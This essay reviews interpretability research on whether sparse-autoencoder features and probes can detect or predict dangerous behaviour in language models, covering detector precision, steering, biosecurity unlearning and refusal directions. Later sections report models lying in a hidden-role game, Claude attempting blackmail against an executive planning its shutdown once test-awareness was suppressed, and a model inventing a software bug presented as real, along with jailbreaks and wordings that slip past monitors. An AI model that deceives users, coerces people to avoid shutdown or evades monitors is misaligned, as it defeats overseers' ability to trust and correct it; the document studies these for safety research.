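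The same arithmetic makes a high AUROC less impressive. One minus the AUROC is the chance that a random harmless request scores higher than a random dangerous one. At an AUROC of 0.90, an average of about 100,000 harmless requests in the million score higher than a dangerous one. That average falls to about 40,000 at 0.96 and about 1,000 at 0.999. A few dangerous requests with very low scores can account for most of the average, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 might still be useful for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring recall only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving more weight to the lower rates.

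A detector that catches 80% of dangerous requests would need a false-positive rate of about one in 12,500 for half of its alarms to be true. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 37,500 harmless requests with no false alarms, almost ten times the total number of examples in DeepMind's test on unfamiliar text. The published studies of features are too small to show whether any feature is that precise.

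Companies can accept low precision if an alarm only triggers a closer look. Suppose a stronger classifier examines the 1,080 flagged requests in the first example, keeping 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 88%. But the harmless requests that the first detector flagged are likely to be the confusing ones. If the second classifier keeps 20% of them, 200 false alarms remain and precision falls to 26%.

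A second stage also can't catch the 20 dangerous requests that the first one missed. An attacker only needs a wording that gets past the first detector, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could make a combined system easier to defeat than its accuracy on a fixed test suggests.

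## Does an active feature always influence the output?

A feature can be among the most active on a prompt and hardly affect the answer, while a much weaker one helps determine it. This matters to anyone who sees an active biological-weapons feature and wants to predict what the model will write, though it makes little difference to a monitor that only has to detect a subject.

### Activation, ablation and attribution

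Templeton and colleagues studied how Claude 3 Sonnet completes the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They ablated every active feature, one token at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer, "Sacramento", over its most likely wrong answer, "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers.

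Someone looking only at activations would probably have missed most of this. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effect.

Highly active features often respond to details of the wording. Another prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which the model should complete with "sad". The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects on this answer. Excluding features that respond to the start of a text, the second and third most active features responded to the "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone".

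A feature affects the answer only if later layers use what it adds to the activations. If they ignore its direction on a particular prompt, even a large value changes nothing. Ablation measures this directly but needs a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token. Attribution is a cheaper estimate:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the feature's value and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The gradient $g$ shows how a tiny change in the activations would alter the gap between the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $g$ is (0.05, 2), a feature for the word "basketball" points along (1, 0), and the Lakers feature points along (0, 1):

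| Feature | Value | $g \cdot d_i$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "basketball" | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Lakers | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |

The word feature is more than five times as active as the Lakers feature, but the Lakers feature contributes over seven times as much. If the estimates are right, removing the Lakers feature would divide the odds of "Sacramento" against "Albany" by about 20, compared with about 1.5 for the word feature.

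In the basketball example, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effect. Across this prompt and the one about John, ablation effects correlated much more strongly with attribution (about 0.81) than with activation (0.12). These results come from two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues call the basketball example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the influential features mostly reflected the words of the input or the next word of the output, and showed no interesting intermediate steps.

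Attribution also depends on which tokens are compared. A feature that raises the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" equally gets an attribution of zero, although it may be why the model names a capital at all. Because the measurement covers only the next token, a feature that doesn't affect the first word of a reply could still affect later sentences.

Ablation and attribution can both miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose a later unit adds the values of two features, caps the total at 1, and adds 3 times the result to the answer's logit. If both features have the value 1, removing either one leaves the total at 1, so each has an ablation effect of zero. Their attributions are also zero, because a tiny change to a total of 2 doesn't change the capped value. Yet removing both features lowers the logit by 3. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the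 model doesn't use the concept.

These findings can be consistent with Templeton and colleagues' remark, in a discussion of weak activations, that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour, if the remark is applied to a single feature on different texts. If $g \cdot d_i$ stays the same, doubling the feature's value doubles its attribution. Ranking different features on the same text by their activations fails because $g \cdot d_i$ varies so much between them.

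### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that features whose strongest activations match their label well are often poor at producing the labelled concept. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 from the 2-billion-parameter model and 4,200 from the 9-billion-parameter model. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most, much as Liu and Deng did when comparing weights with the vocabulary.

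A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that also appear in this list. To get its output score, Arad and colleagues ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the feature by ten times the largest value that any feature had on that prompt. They then compared the next-token predictions with the normal ones:

$$\text{output score} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

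Here $r$ is the rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, $p$ is its probability, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If steering makes a listed token the most likely token, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. If the highest-ranked listed token has a probability of only one in a million after steering, the score is practically zero.

A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. Under strong steering, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Its list contained forms of "hair", and moderate steering produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

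Few features had high scores of both kinds. One of these had "contact" at the top of its list, and steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Arad and colleagues think such features are less suitable for steering because they tend to produce words associated with the concept rather than the concept itself.

Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high mainly in the last third. Features in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues found Claude 3 Sonnet's weapons features, tended to score low on both. A middle-layer feature with a low output score may still influence the output by acting through later features, without promoting any particular word.

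Arad and colleagues then tested whether output scores identify features that are good for steering. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from dropping the early layers, since features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 before further selection. The test is partly circular, because the output score measures whether steering promotes these same tokens.

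AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the benchmark combines the three ratings. When AxBench's creators tested SAE features, even simple methods beat them. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with and without selection:

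| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns an intervention from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

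Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, which is true relative to the scores AxBench first reported. Compared with their own unselected features, the score rose by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The score after selection also appears to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, which would somewhat favor their method over methods scored on every concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended SAEs more strongly in *Steering LLMs?*, whose subtitle claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They thought that poor labels might explain some of the failures, so they took labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by subject, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. They matched each feature to the tag that best fitted the posts on which it was active, then kept the 50 best matches among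 features with an output score of at least 0.001.

With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench, though prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. They found that features chosen only by how well their activations matched a tag were "surprisingly causal" of the tagged subject, so a careful label can be some evidence of a feature's effect. But they kept only the best 50 matches, which shows what is possible with well-chosen features, and a feature that someone wants to monitor for safety may not be one of them.

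### One feature in different contexts

A feature can also affect the output on one prompt but not on another. When Templeton and colleagues changed the basketball prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, the features for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects. The features for California and Los Angeles now had little effect, because the answer, "Boston", didn't depend on the state.

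Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used three dictionaries for layer 12, each with about 65,000 features and a different SAE design. For each feature, they found many prompts on which it was active, removed the feature, and recorded the change in the logits of all possible next tokens.

To isolate the feature's effect, they compared the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature. Comparing the reconstruction without the feature to the original activations would have mixed the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error. If a feature always does the same thing, the changes it causes should point in roughly the same direction on every prompt, even if their size varies.

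Such consistency was rare in all three dictionaries. To explain the variation, Hoang and colleagues distinguished "value-like" features, which carry a fixed piece of information, from "pointer-like" features, which help with an operation whose result depends on the prompt. They studied value-like features with prompts about which country a city is in, and pointer-like features with tasks such as finding an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and copying the word that followed it.

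A copying feature might have no consistent direction, even if it has the same function on every prompt. Suppose removing it always lowers the logit of the word to be copied by 2. The logits for "apple" and "table" then change by (−2, 0) on a prompt where "apple" is copied, and by (0, −2) on one where "table" is copied. No single direction accounts for more than half of the two changes, measured by their squared size. With 1,000 different words to copy, the limit would be 0.1%. Predicting which word the feature will affect therefore requires knowing the rest of the prompt.

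The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered in this way. The effects of value-like features more often had some structure, but usually varied along several directions. Part of this difference may come from how the features were found. Hoang and colleagues found value-like features by searching for a set that could change the country in the model's answer, and looked for pointer-like features among features that were repeatedly active on prompts the model completed correctly.

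The group sizes also suggest that a single fact can depend on a large part of a dictionary. The search for features that could change a city's country selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, up to a fifth of the dictionary. The groups for the three purely pointer-like tasks contained between 4 and 78 features.

Hoang and colleagues did not study dangerous subjects. A feature for a particular pathogen might have moderately predictable effects, like a feature for Paris. The effects of a feature for harmful intent seem more likely to depend on what the user is asking for, so the feature's average effect across many prompts could poorly predict its effect on any one prompt.

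### Steering beyond the normal range

Researchers often check a feature's label with a single steering experiment. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that one experiment is not enough. They recommend a grid of experiments that vary the steering strength and compare a single feature with a group of features and with random directions.

They applied the grid to small chat models answering questions about themselves. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature's strongest examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a steering strength of +500, the model dropped the disclaimers and began to write like a contemplative philosopher. At +1,000, none of the answers contained a disclaimer. Based on the label, increasing the feature should have raised the share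 of disclaimers or kept it high. The label correctly described when the feature was active but not the effect of increasing it.

This result is limited because only a minority of the answers at +500 were fully coherent and the steering was very strong. The activations at the steered layer had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompt and about 840 on the generated text, so a strength of +1,000 could add more than the original activation. Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example. Reducing a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with coherent answers that used "we". The loss of the disclaimers fits the feature's label, but one could not have predicted the "we" from it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for more coherent switches among the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found none.

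They also found that common checks for broken text were too lenient. In some experiments, programs that look for loops and abnormal lengths flagged no broken answers even though vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of normal. Steering can therefore appear to change the subject or style when the model is partly failing to write coherent text.

One experiment involved three features with labels related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Reducing any one of them left unrelated answers intact, including a recipe for tomato soup, but reducing all three turned such answers into sentences with placeholders instead of content. The size of the disturbance alone did not explain this. By a strict test, 7 of 72 answers had placeholders when the three features were reduced, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount. The overall result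 also held in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, although the damage took a different form in each model.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are together necessary for writing with real content. I think this conclusion is too strong. Their method subtracts a fixed amount along each feature's direction, whatever the feature's value. If a feature is inactive on a recipe, ablating it would change nothing, but subtracting 500 along its direction moves the activations to a point that no ordinary value of the feature could produce. The experiment shows that this disturbance disrupts the model's writing, but not whether the three features normally help the model write recipes.

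The same problem affects attempts to show what a feature does by increasing it. To get interesting results, Templeton and colleagues usually had to set features outside their observed range, up to ten times the maximum in either direction. They suspected this was because related features are usually active together, while steering changes only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically wrote nonsense.

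Suppose a feature never exceeds 2 on ordinary text, and a later unit adds to a harmful answer only when the feature exceeds 5:

| Value of the feature | How it arises | Amount above the later unit's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typical activating text | 0 |
| 2 | Strongest ordinary text | 0 |
| 20 | Steering at ten times the maximum | 15 |

Steering with this feature would reliably produce the harmful answer, even though the feature would never contribute to one by this route in ordinary use. Steering proves that the model can produce the output when someone adds enough of that direction. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation, and Claude alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. They cautioned that this did not mean Claude would say such things when operating normally.

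When steering a feature fails to change the output, the result is also hard to interpret. The feature may affect the output only in combination with other features, or it may contribute to an operation that needs particular information in the prompt.

The evidence is stronger when steering and an experiment on ordinary activations support the same conclusion. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activates on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When Claude worked out the result of code involving addition, this feature, at its natural value, was among the ten with the highest attribution. They then gave Claude code that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its maximum. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The attribution suggests that the feature contributes to addition in ordinary use,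 and the steering shows that it can make Claude add when the code doesn't. Ablating the feature on a varied set of addition problems would show how often Claude depends on it.

### Suppressing biosecurity knowledge

In the closest test on dangerous knowledge, *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by suppressing the features active on texts about it. Their method permanently changes the model's weights, unlike steering at run time, so someone who downloads the model can't just switch the intervention off.

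They chose the features automatically by comparing research abstracts about expert-level virology with abstracts about general biology, using 5,000 of each. They first ranked features by how many more tokens activated them in the virology texts. From the top of this ranking, they kept those whose total activation on virology was several times that on general biology, or at least above a set ratio. The following made-up example keeps the two features with the largest difference and then requires a ratio of at least 3:

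| Feature | Activating tokens: virology, general | Difference | Ratio of total activation | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of viruses | 6,000, 500 | 5,500 | 15 | Yes |
| Commas | 81,000, 78,000 | 3,000 | 1.04 | No |
| One rare pathogen | 40, 0 | 40 | Extremely high | No |

The ratio removes the comma feature, but the rare pathogen's feature is already excluded by then because its difference is too small. A procedure like this will tend to find features for the subject as a whole and could miss a rare agent that matters more. The procedure doesn't use the features' labels, so a wrong label can't affect which features it selects.

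Ashuach and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. The training lowered the chosen features' values on virology texts while keeping the model's activations on general biology close to the originals. A further term in the loss, based on a small set of sentences about the subject, helped to keep the model's writing coherent. They measured the result with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology from a benchmark called WMDP and on ordinary school and college biology:

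| Model | Hazardous questions, before and after | Ordinary biology, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3%, 30.9% | 76.8%, 74.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.3%, 29.7% | 55.3%, 54.5% |

Guessing among four answers would score 25%, so both models lost about 85% of their advantage over guessing on the hazardous questions and no more than about 5% on the ordinary ones. The fluency rating of their writing about biology fell from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2 for Llama and from 1.07 to 0.92 for Gemma. RMU, an earlier method that alters the activations as a whole, reduced the hazardous scores by a similar amount but reduced the ordinary biology scores more, to 67.8% for Llama and 48.8% for Gemma.

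These results suggest that features chosen only because they are active on a dangerous subject can help locate the knowledge behind the model's answers. They are also more relevant to ordinary use than most steering experiments, because the training pushed the features down towards zero rather than far above their normal range.

But the training changed the weights, and many different weight changes can lower a feature's value. For instance, the model might stop retrieving facts about viruses in an earlier layer, which would lower both the feature's value and the score even if the feature had not caused the correct answers. Ablating the chosen features in the original model, with its weights unchanged, would test whether they caused those answers. The group result also provides little evidence about any one feature, since some of those chosen may have had no effect on the answers.

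## When a dangerous concept is active, what decides how the model responds?

The response depends on who is speaking, what they want done with the concept, how the developers trained the model to handle such requests, and what the model computes later. Five messages could all activate a feature for biological weapons:

| Message | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Why did a certain country end its biological weapons programme? | Answer the question |
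| What does the treaty on biological weapons forbid? | Answer the question |
| Translate this news report about a suspected attack. | Translate it |
| Help me make a biological weapon. | Refuse |
| Why did you refuse to help me make one? | Explain the refusal |

If the feature takes the same value on all five messages, we can't use it to predict which one the model will refuse. The difference has to come from somewhere else in the activations.

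### Harmfulness and refusal

A model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Researchers had often assumed that one direction in the activations represented both harmfulness and refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on three small open chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

They read the activations on the last token of the user's request. They read them again on the last of the marker tokens that chat software adds to show that the assistant's turn comes next. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored new requests by which average their activations $h$ resembled more:

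$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

The two groups differ both in harmfulness and in the model's response, so the score could be measuring either one. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the average scores followed harmfulness. Accepted harmful requests scored like other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests scored like other harmless ones. At the last marker token, the scores followed the response instead.

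Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each request two scores, one for harmfulness at the end of the request and one for refusal on the last marker, both averaged over all layers. Each score is only a difference between two similarities, although they call the scores the model's "beliefs". In a made-up example, a request has a similarity of 0.7 to the harmful average and 0.5 to the harmless one, so its harmfulness score is 0.2. On the last marker, its similarity is 0.4 to the refused average and 0.65 to the accepted one, so its refusal score is −0.25. The model represents this request as harmful but is still likely to answer it.

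This combination was common, though its frequency varied between models:

| Model | Accepted harmful requests with a positive harmfulness score | Refused harmless requests with a negative harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama 2, nearly every harmful request that the model accepted still counted as harmful by this measure. In the other two models, more than 40% of the accepted harmful requests did not. The models may have accepted those requests because they did not represent them as harmful in the first place. The cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and a different one would change the percentages.

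When the researchers further trained a model to accept harmful requests, its harmfulness scores on new harmful requests stayed almost the same. Some jailbreaks also lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high. With one kind of jailbreak, however, the harmfulness score was sometimes negative, so a monitor relying on it would miss those prompts.

### Changing one without the other

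To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each as the difference between two averages. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

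Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", a word that models often use to refuse.

| Request | Normal answer | After changing harmfulness | After changing refusal |
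|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Moves towards "Certainly" when increased | Mostly stays "No" when increased |
| Harmful | Certainly | Moves towards "No" when reduced | Mostly stays "Certainly" when reduced |

The harmfulness direction seems to change how the model judges the request. It led to refusals in ordinary conversation but to "Certainly" here, so it can't simply be making the words of a refusal more likely.

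The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because this direction could make requests seem more harmful while also promoting the word "No", which could hide the change in judgement. The harmful requests have the same problem in reverse, because reducing refusal may promote words of agreement, and "Certainly" is already the expected answer. Neutral answers such as A and B would avoid this problem. Some evidence supports the researchers' interpretation, since reducing refusal tended to change the answer on harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", although nothing had made those requests more harmful.

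These directions come from labelled examples, not from an SAE. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier work by Yeo and others that also separated harmfulness from refusal using SAE features, but the harmfulness features often activated on dangerous words in the prompt. Such a feature could activate on all five messages above.

### From a specific danger to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace one refusal in more detail. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with a dangerous mixture of household products, and it refused. In the graph, features for the individual products fed into features for the danger of mixing them. These danger features fed into more general features for harmful requests, which fed into features for the assistant refusing. The refusal features then made the model more likely to begin with "I", the first word of an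 apology.

The conversation format, with a human turn followed by an assistant turn, also activated the refusal features directly. Lindsey and colleagues interpreted this as a default tendency to refuse that other information can override. A weapons feature could therefore be equally active in a chat and on a web page, while the refusal features are active only in the chat.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the specific danger, Haiku still refused but no longer warned about that danger. The refusal in this case depended on the general features for harmful requests.

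The 2024 result from Claude 3 Sonnet is consistent with this, because the feature that contributed most to "cannot" was a general one for harmful content, not one for the drug in the request. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that harmfulness directions varied more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that ordinary training text teaches the model about specific harms, and that fine-tuning then connects those harms to a general representation of harmful requests.

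If that is right, the connection can fail even when the agent's own feature works. A model might have a good feature for a rare agent but connect it only weakly to the general features, perhaps because few examples in its safety training mentioned the agent. The agent's feature would activate strongly, but the model might still not refuse. The graph describes only one prompt about a familiar household danger, so it can't show how often this happens.

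### Discussing a behaviour and doing it

Some features have labels that name a behaviour, such as deception. Because these labels come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, a "deception" feature may respond to an honest essay about fraud but not to a lie, since people who lie usually avoid mentioning deception.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for such features while models were lying. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to opposing teams and one player is a hidden leader. Each model received an invented record of a game that had reached its decisive moment, with the model as the hidden leader. The other players then demanded to know its team. The model would probably lose if it told the truth, but might win if it lied.

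All 38 models lied at least once. This is a weak measure of how often they lie, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies in 10% of trials has about a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials.

The researchers then examined a public dictionary for a Gemma 2 model. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably, and it may have responded to the game's hidden roles rather than the lie. Comparing its activation during lies and during honest answers at the same point in the game would help to show which.

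Researchers also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features labeled as related to deception. The model kept lying about its team when they turned these features down as far as the software allowed, and also when they turned them up. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, as expected.

The results of *The Secret Agenda* show that a label is a poor reason to expect a feature to detect or control a behaviour, but the subtitle's claim that current safety tools are "blind" to strategic lying is too strong. Other features may have represented the lie, or many features may have represented it together, in which case turning them down separately could have little effect. The lies were also told in a game where everyone expects lying, and a model might represent that differently from deceiving a user. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

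The researchers had more success with unlabelled features in a second test, which asked whether a model would trade illegally on inside information. Across 149 prompts, average feature values differed between cases where the model traded and cases where it refused. But the features that best separated these cases had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These labels describe the subject and format of trading, so the separation may have little to do with dishonesty. The researchers also showed the separation mainly in plots that group similar cases, not by predicting the model's behaviour on new ones.

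### Detecting different kinds of lies

A fairer way to test SAE features is to train a lie detector on many of them together, without relying on their labels. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) did this for Gemma 2 27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on 1,000 examples that included inventions, omissions and exaggerations, using either the raw activations or the values of 131,072 features from the same layer. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie.

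The table gives the AUROC of ordinary linear probes. The last column is for a probe on raw activations. The researchers trained it on half of the same test collection, after adding a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
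| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

SAE features did about as well as raw activations, and both were usually little better than guessing. The last column suggests that the activations do contain information about lying, but that a probe trained on one kind of lie doesn't necessarily detect another. Some of the advantage in that column could come from accidental patterns within each collection. Moustafa and colleagues did not test for statistical significance and examined SAE features at only one layer, so small differences between the middle columns mean little.

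The bottom row matters most for dangerous knowledge. Its AUROC of 0.35 means that the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in about 65 of every 100 pairs. For another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the AUROC was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. Moustafa and colleagues think the direction for a simple invention may be reversed when a model denies hazardous knowledge under pressure to be safe, and that the gap between the training and test texts also contributed. Perhaps a denial resembles a cautious refusal, which would have been labeled honest in the training examples.

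Whatever the cause, a low deception score would be misleading here. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.14 to 0.86, but someone would have to know what kind of lie the model was telling before deciding to reverse it.

### Facts that a model knows and denies

Researchers often have to train a model to keep a secret before they can study how it hides knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead used models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often made false claims about these subjects but sometimes answered correctly.

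The researchers wrote 90 test questions that together covered more than 1,500 correct facts. They chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly, so the results don't show how often these models give false answers in general. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen3 model stated 26% of the facts. After training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it stated 73%. The training contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have already stored many of them.

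The models could also recognise their own false answers, especially when the answers were attributed to another model. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a Qwen3 model one of its answers as if another model had written it, the Qwen3 model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking it directly whether its last answer was inaccurate worked less well, and the smaller model reported inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

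Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features added little. Casademunt and colleagues trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on web text and chat conversations. When they labelled the features, they excluded texts containing keywords about the censored subjects, because such examples might have revealed the answers. They then looked for features that were unusually active at the start of the model's reply, favouring those rarely active elsewhere.

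A few features seemed informative. A question about how practitioners of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, organise protests abroad activated a feature for handing out leaflets, which practitioners often do, even though the question did not mention leaflets. However, this could be a general association with protests rather than a specific fact that the model was hiding. Most features were closely tied to the words that activated them, and the researchers found no evidence that the dictionary was an effective way to uncover hidden knowledge. They do not rule out better results in future models.

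A similar failure is possible with weapons. A feature for a pathogen might be active while the model outputs text denying any knowledge of it. The feature would show that the model represents the pathogen, but neither the feature nor the denial would establish whether the model has learned a particular fact about it.

### Concepts that reach the answer

The July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Anthropic researchers, came closer to separating what a model represents from what it uses to answer. The title refers to a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the idea by noting that people can describe and reason with only part of what their brains process.

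The researchers looked for representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer on the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a tiny change in the first would affect the second, and the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts. They then combined this average with the numbers the model uses to score its next word, which gave them a direction for every token in the vocabulary. This method, called the Jacobian lens, can show which words the activations tend to promote, even if the model never says them.

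In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks. The researchers exchanged the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in the activations on the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
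| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence interrupts the Spanish) | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all the tasks. Changing it almost always changed the answer when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had little effect when the model continued the text or noticed the interruption. The overall pattern held across eight passages. So the same representation can be present in two tasks and affect the answer in only one of them.

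The swap covered only the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish by drawing on the original passage. A second experiment avoided this problem by intervening on every token. The researchers gave the model text broken into lines of about 46 characters and changed the line length in the lens from the forties to the sixties. When asked for the length, the model answered 65 instead of 46, but it still broke lines in the original place when it continued the text, so it must have used some other representation of the length there.

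Translating a news report about biological weapons might resemble continuing the Spanish passage, where the concept could be active without much effect on the output. If the user then asked what the report was about, the same representation could determine the answer. Removing the concept during both tasks could test this.

Only a small part of a concept's representation may matter for a given answer. The researchers tested this on 90 questions that require an unstated step, such as working out that the animal that spins webs is a spider before giving its number of legs. They found a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's lens part changed the answer as expected on 61% of the questions.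 Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens part in later layers.

A detector for a weapons concept could therefore be measuring mostly the part that has little influence on the answer. It might still identify the subject very accurately, but changes in its score would predict the model's answer poorly.

### Thinking of blackmail without attempting it

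The same researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. As the model read the executive's emails, the lens showed words including "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as the beginning of "blackmail". But the model did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs.

The researchers interpret some of these words as signs that the model was considering coercion, but the words could mean only that it recognised the kind of story it was reading. Either way, predicting blackmail from these words would have been wrong every time.

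The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for a group of such words, the model said that the scenario was a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%. With those directions removed, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, but not the only one, because it still declined in 93% of the runs, giving ethical reasons in most of them. A forecast based only on the blackmail concept would leave out both the ethical reasoning and the suspicion of a test.

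The word "fake" also shows why it matters whose behaviour a concept describes. It appeared in at least three situations:

| Situation | What "fake" probably described |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario | The scenario |
| Opus 4.5 read invented search results | Someone else's text |
| Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug and present it as real | Its own work |

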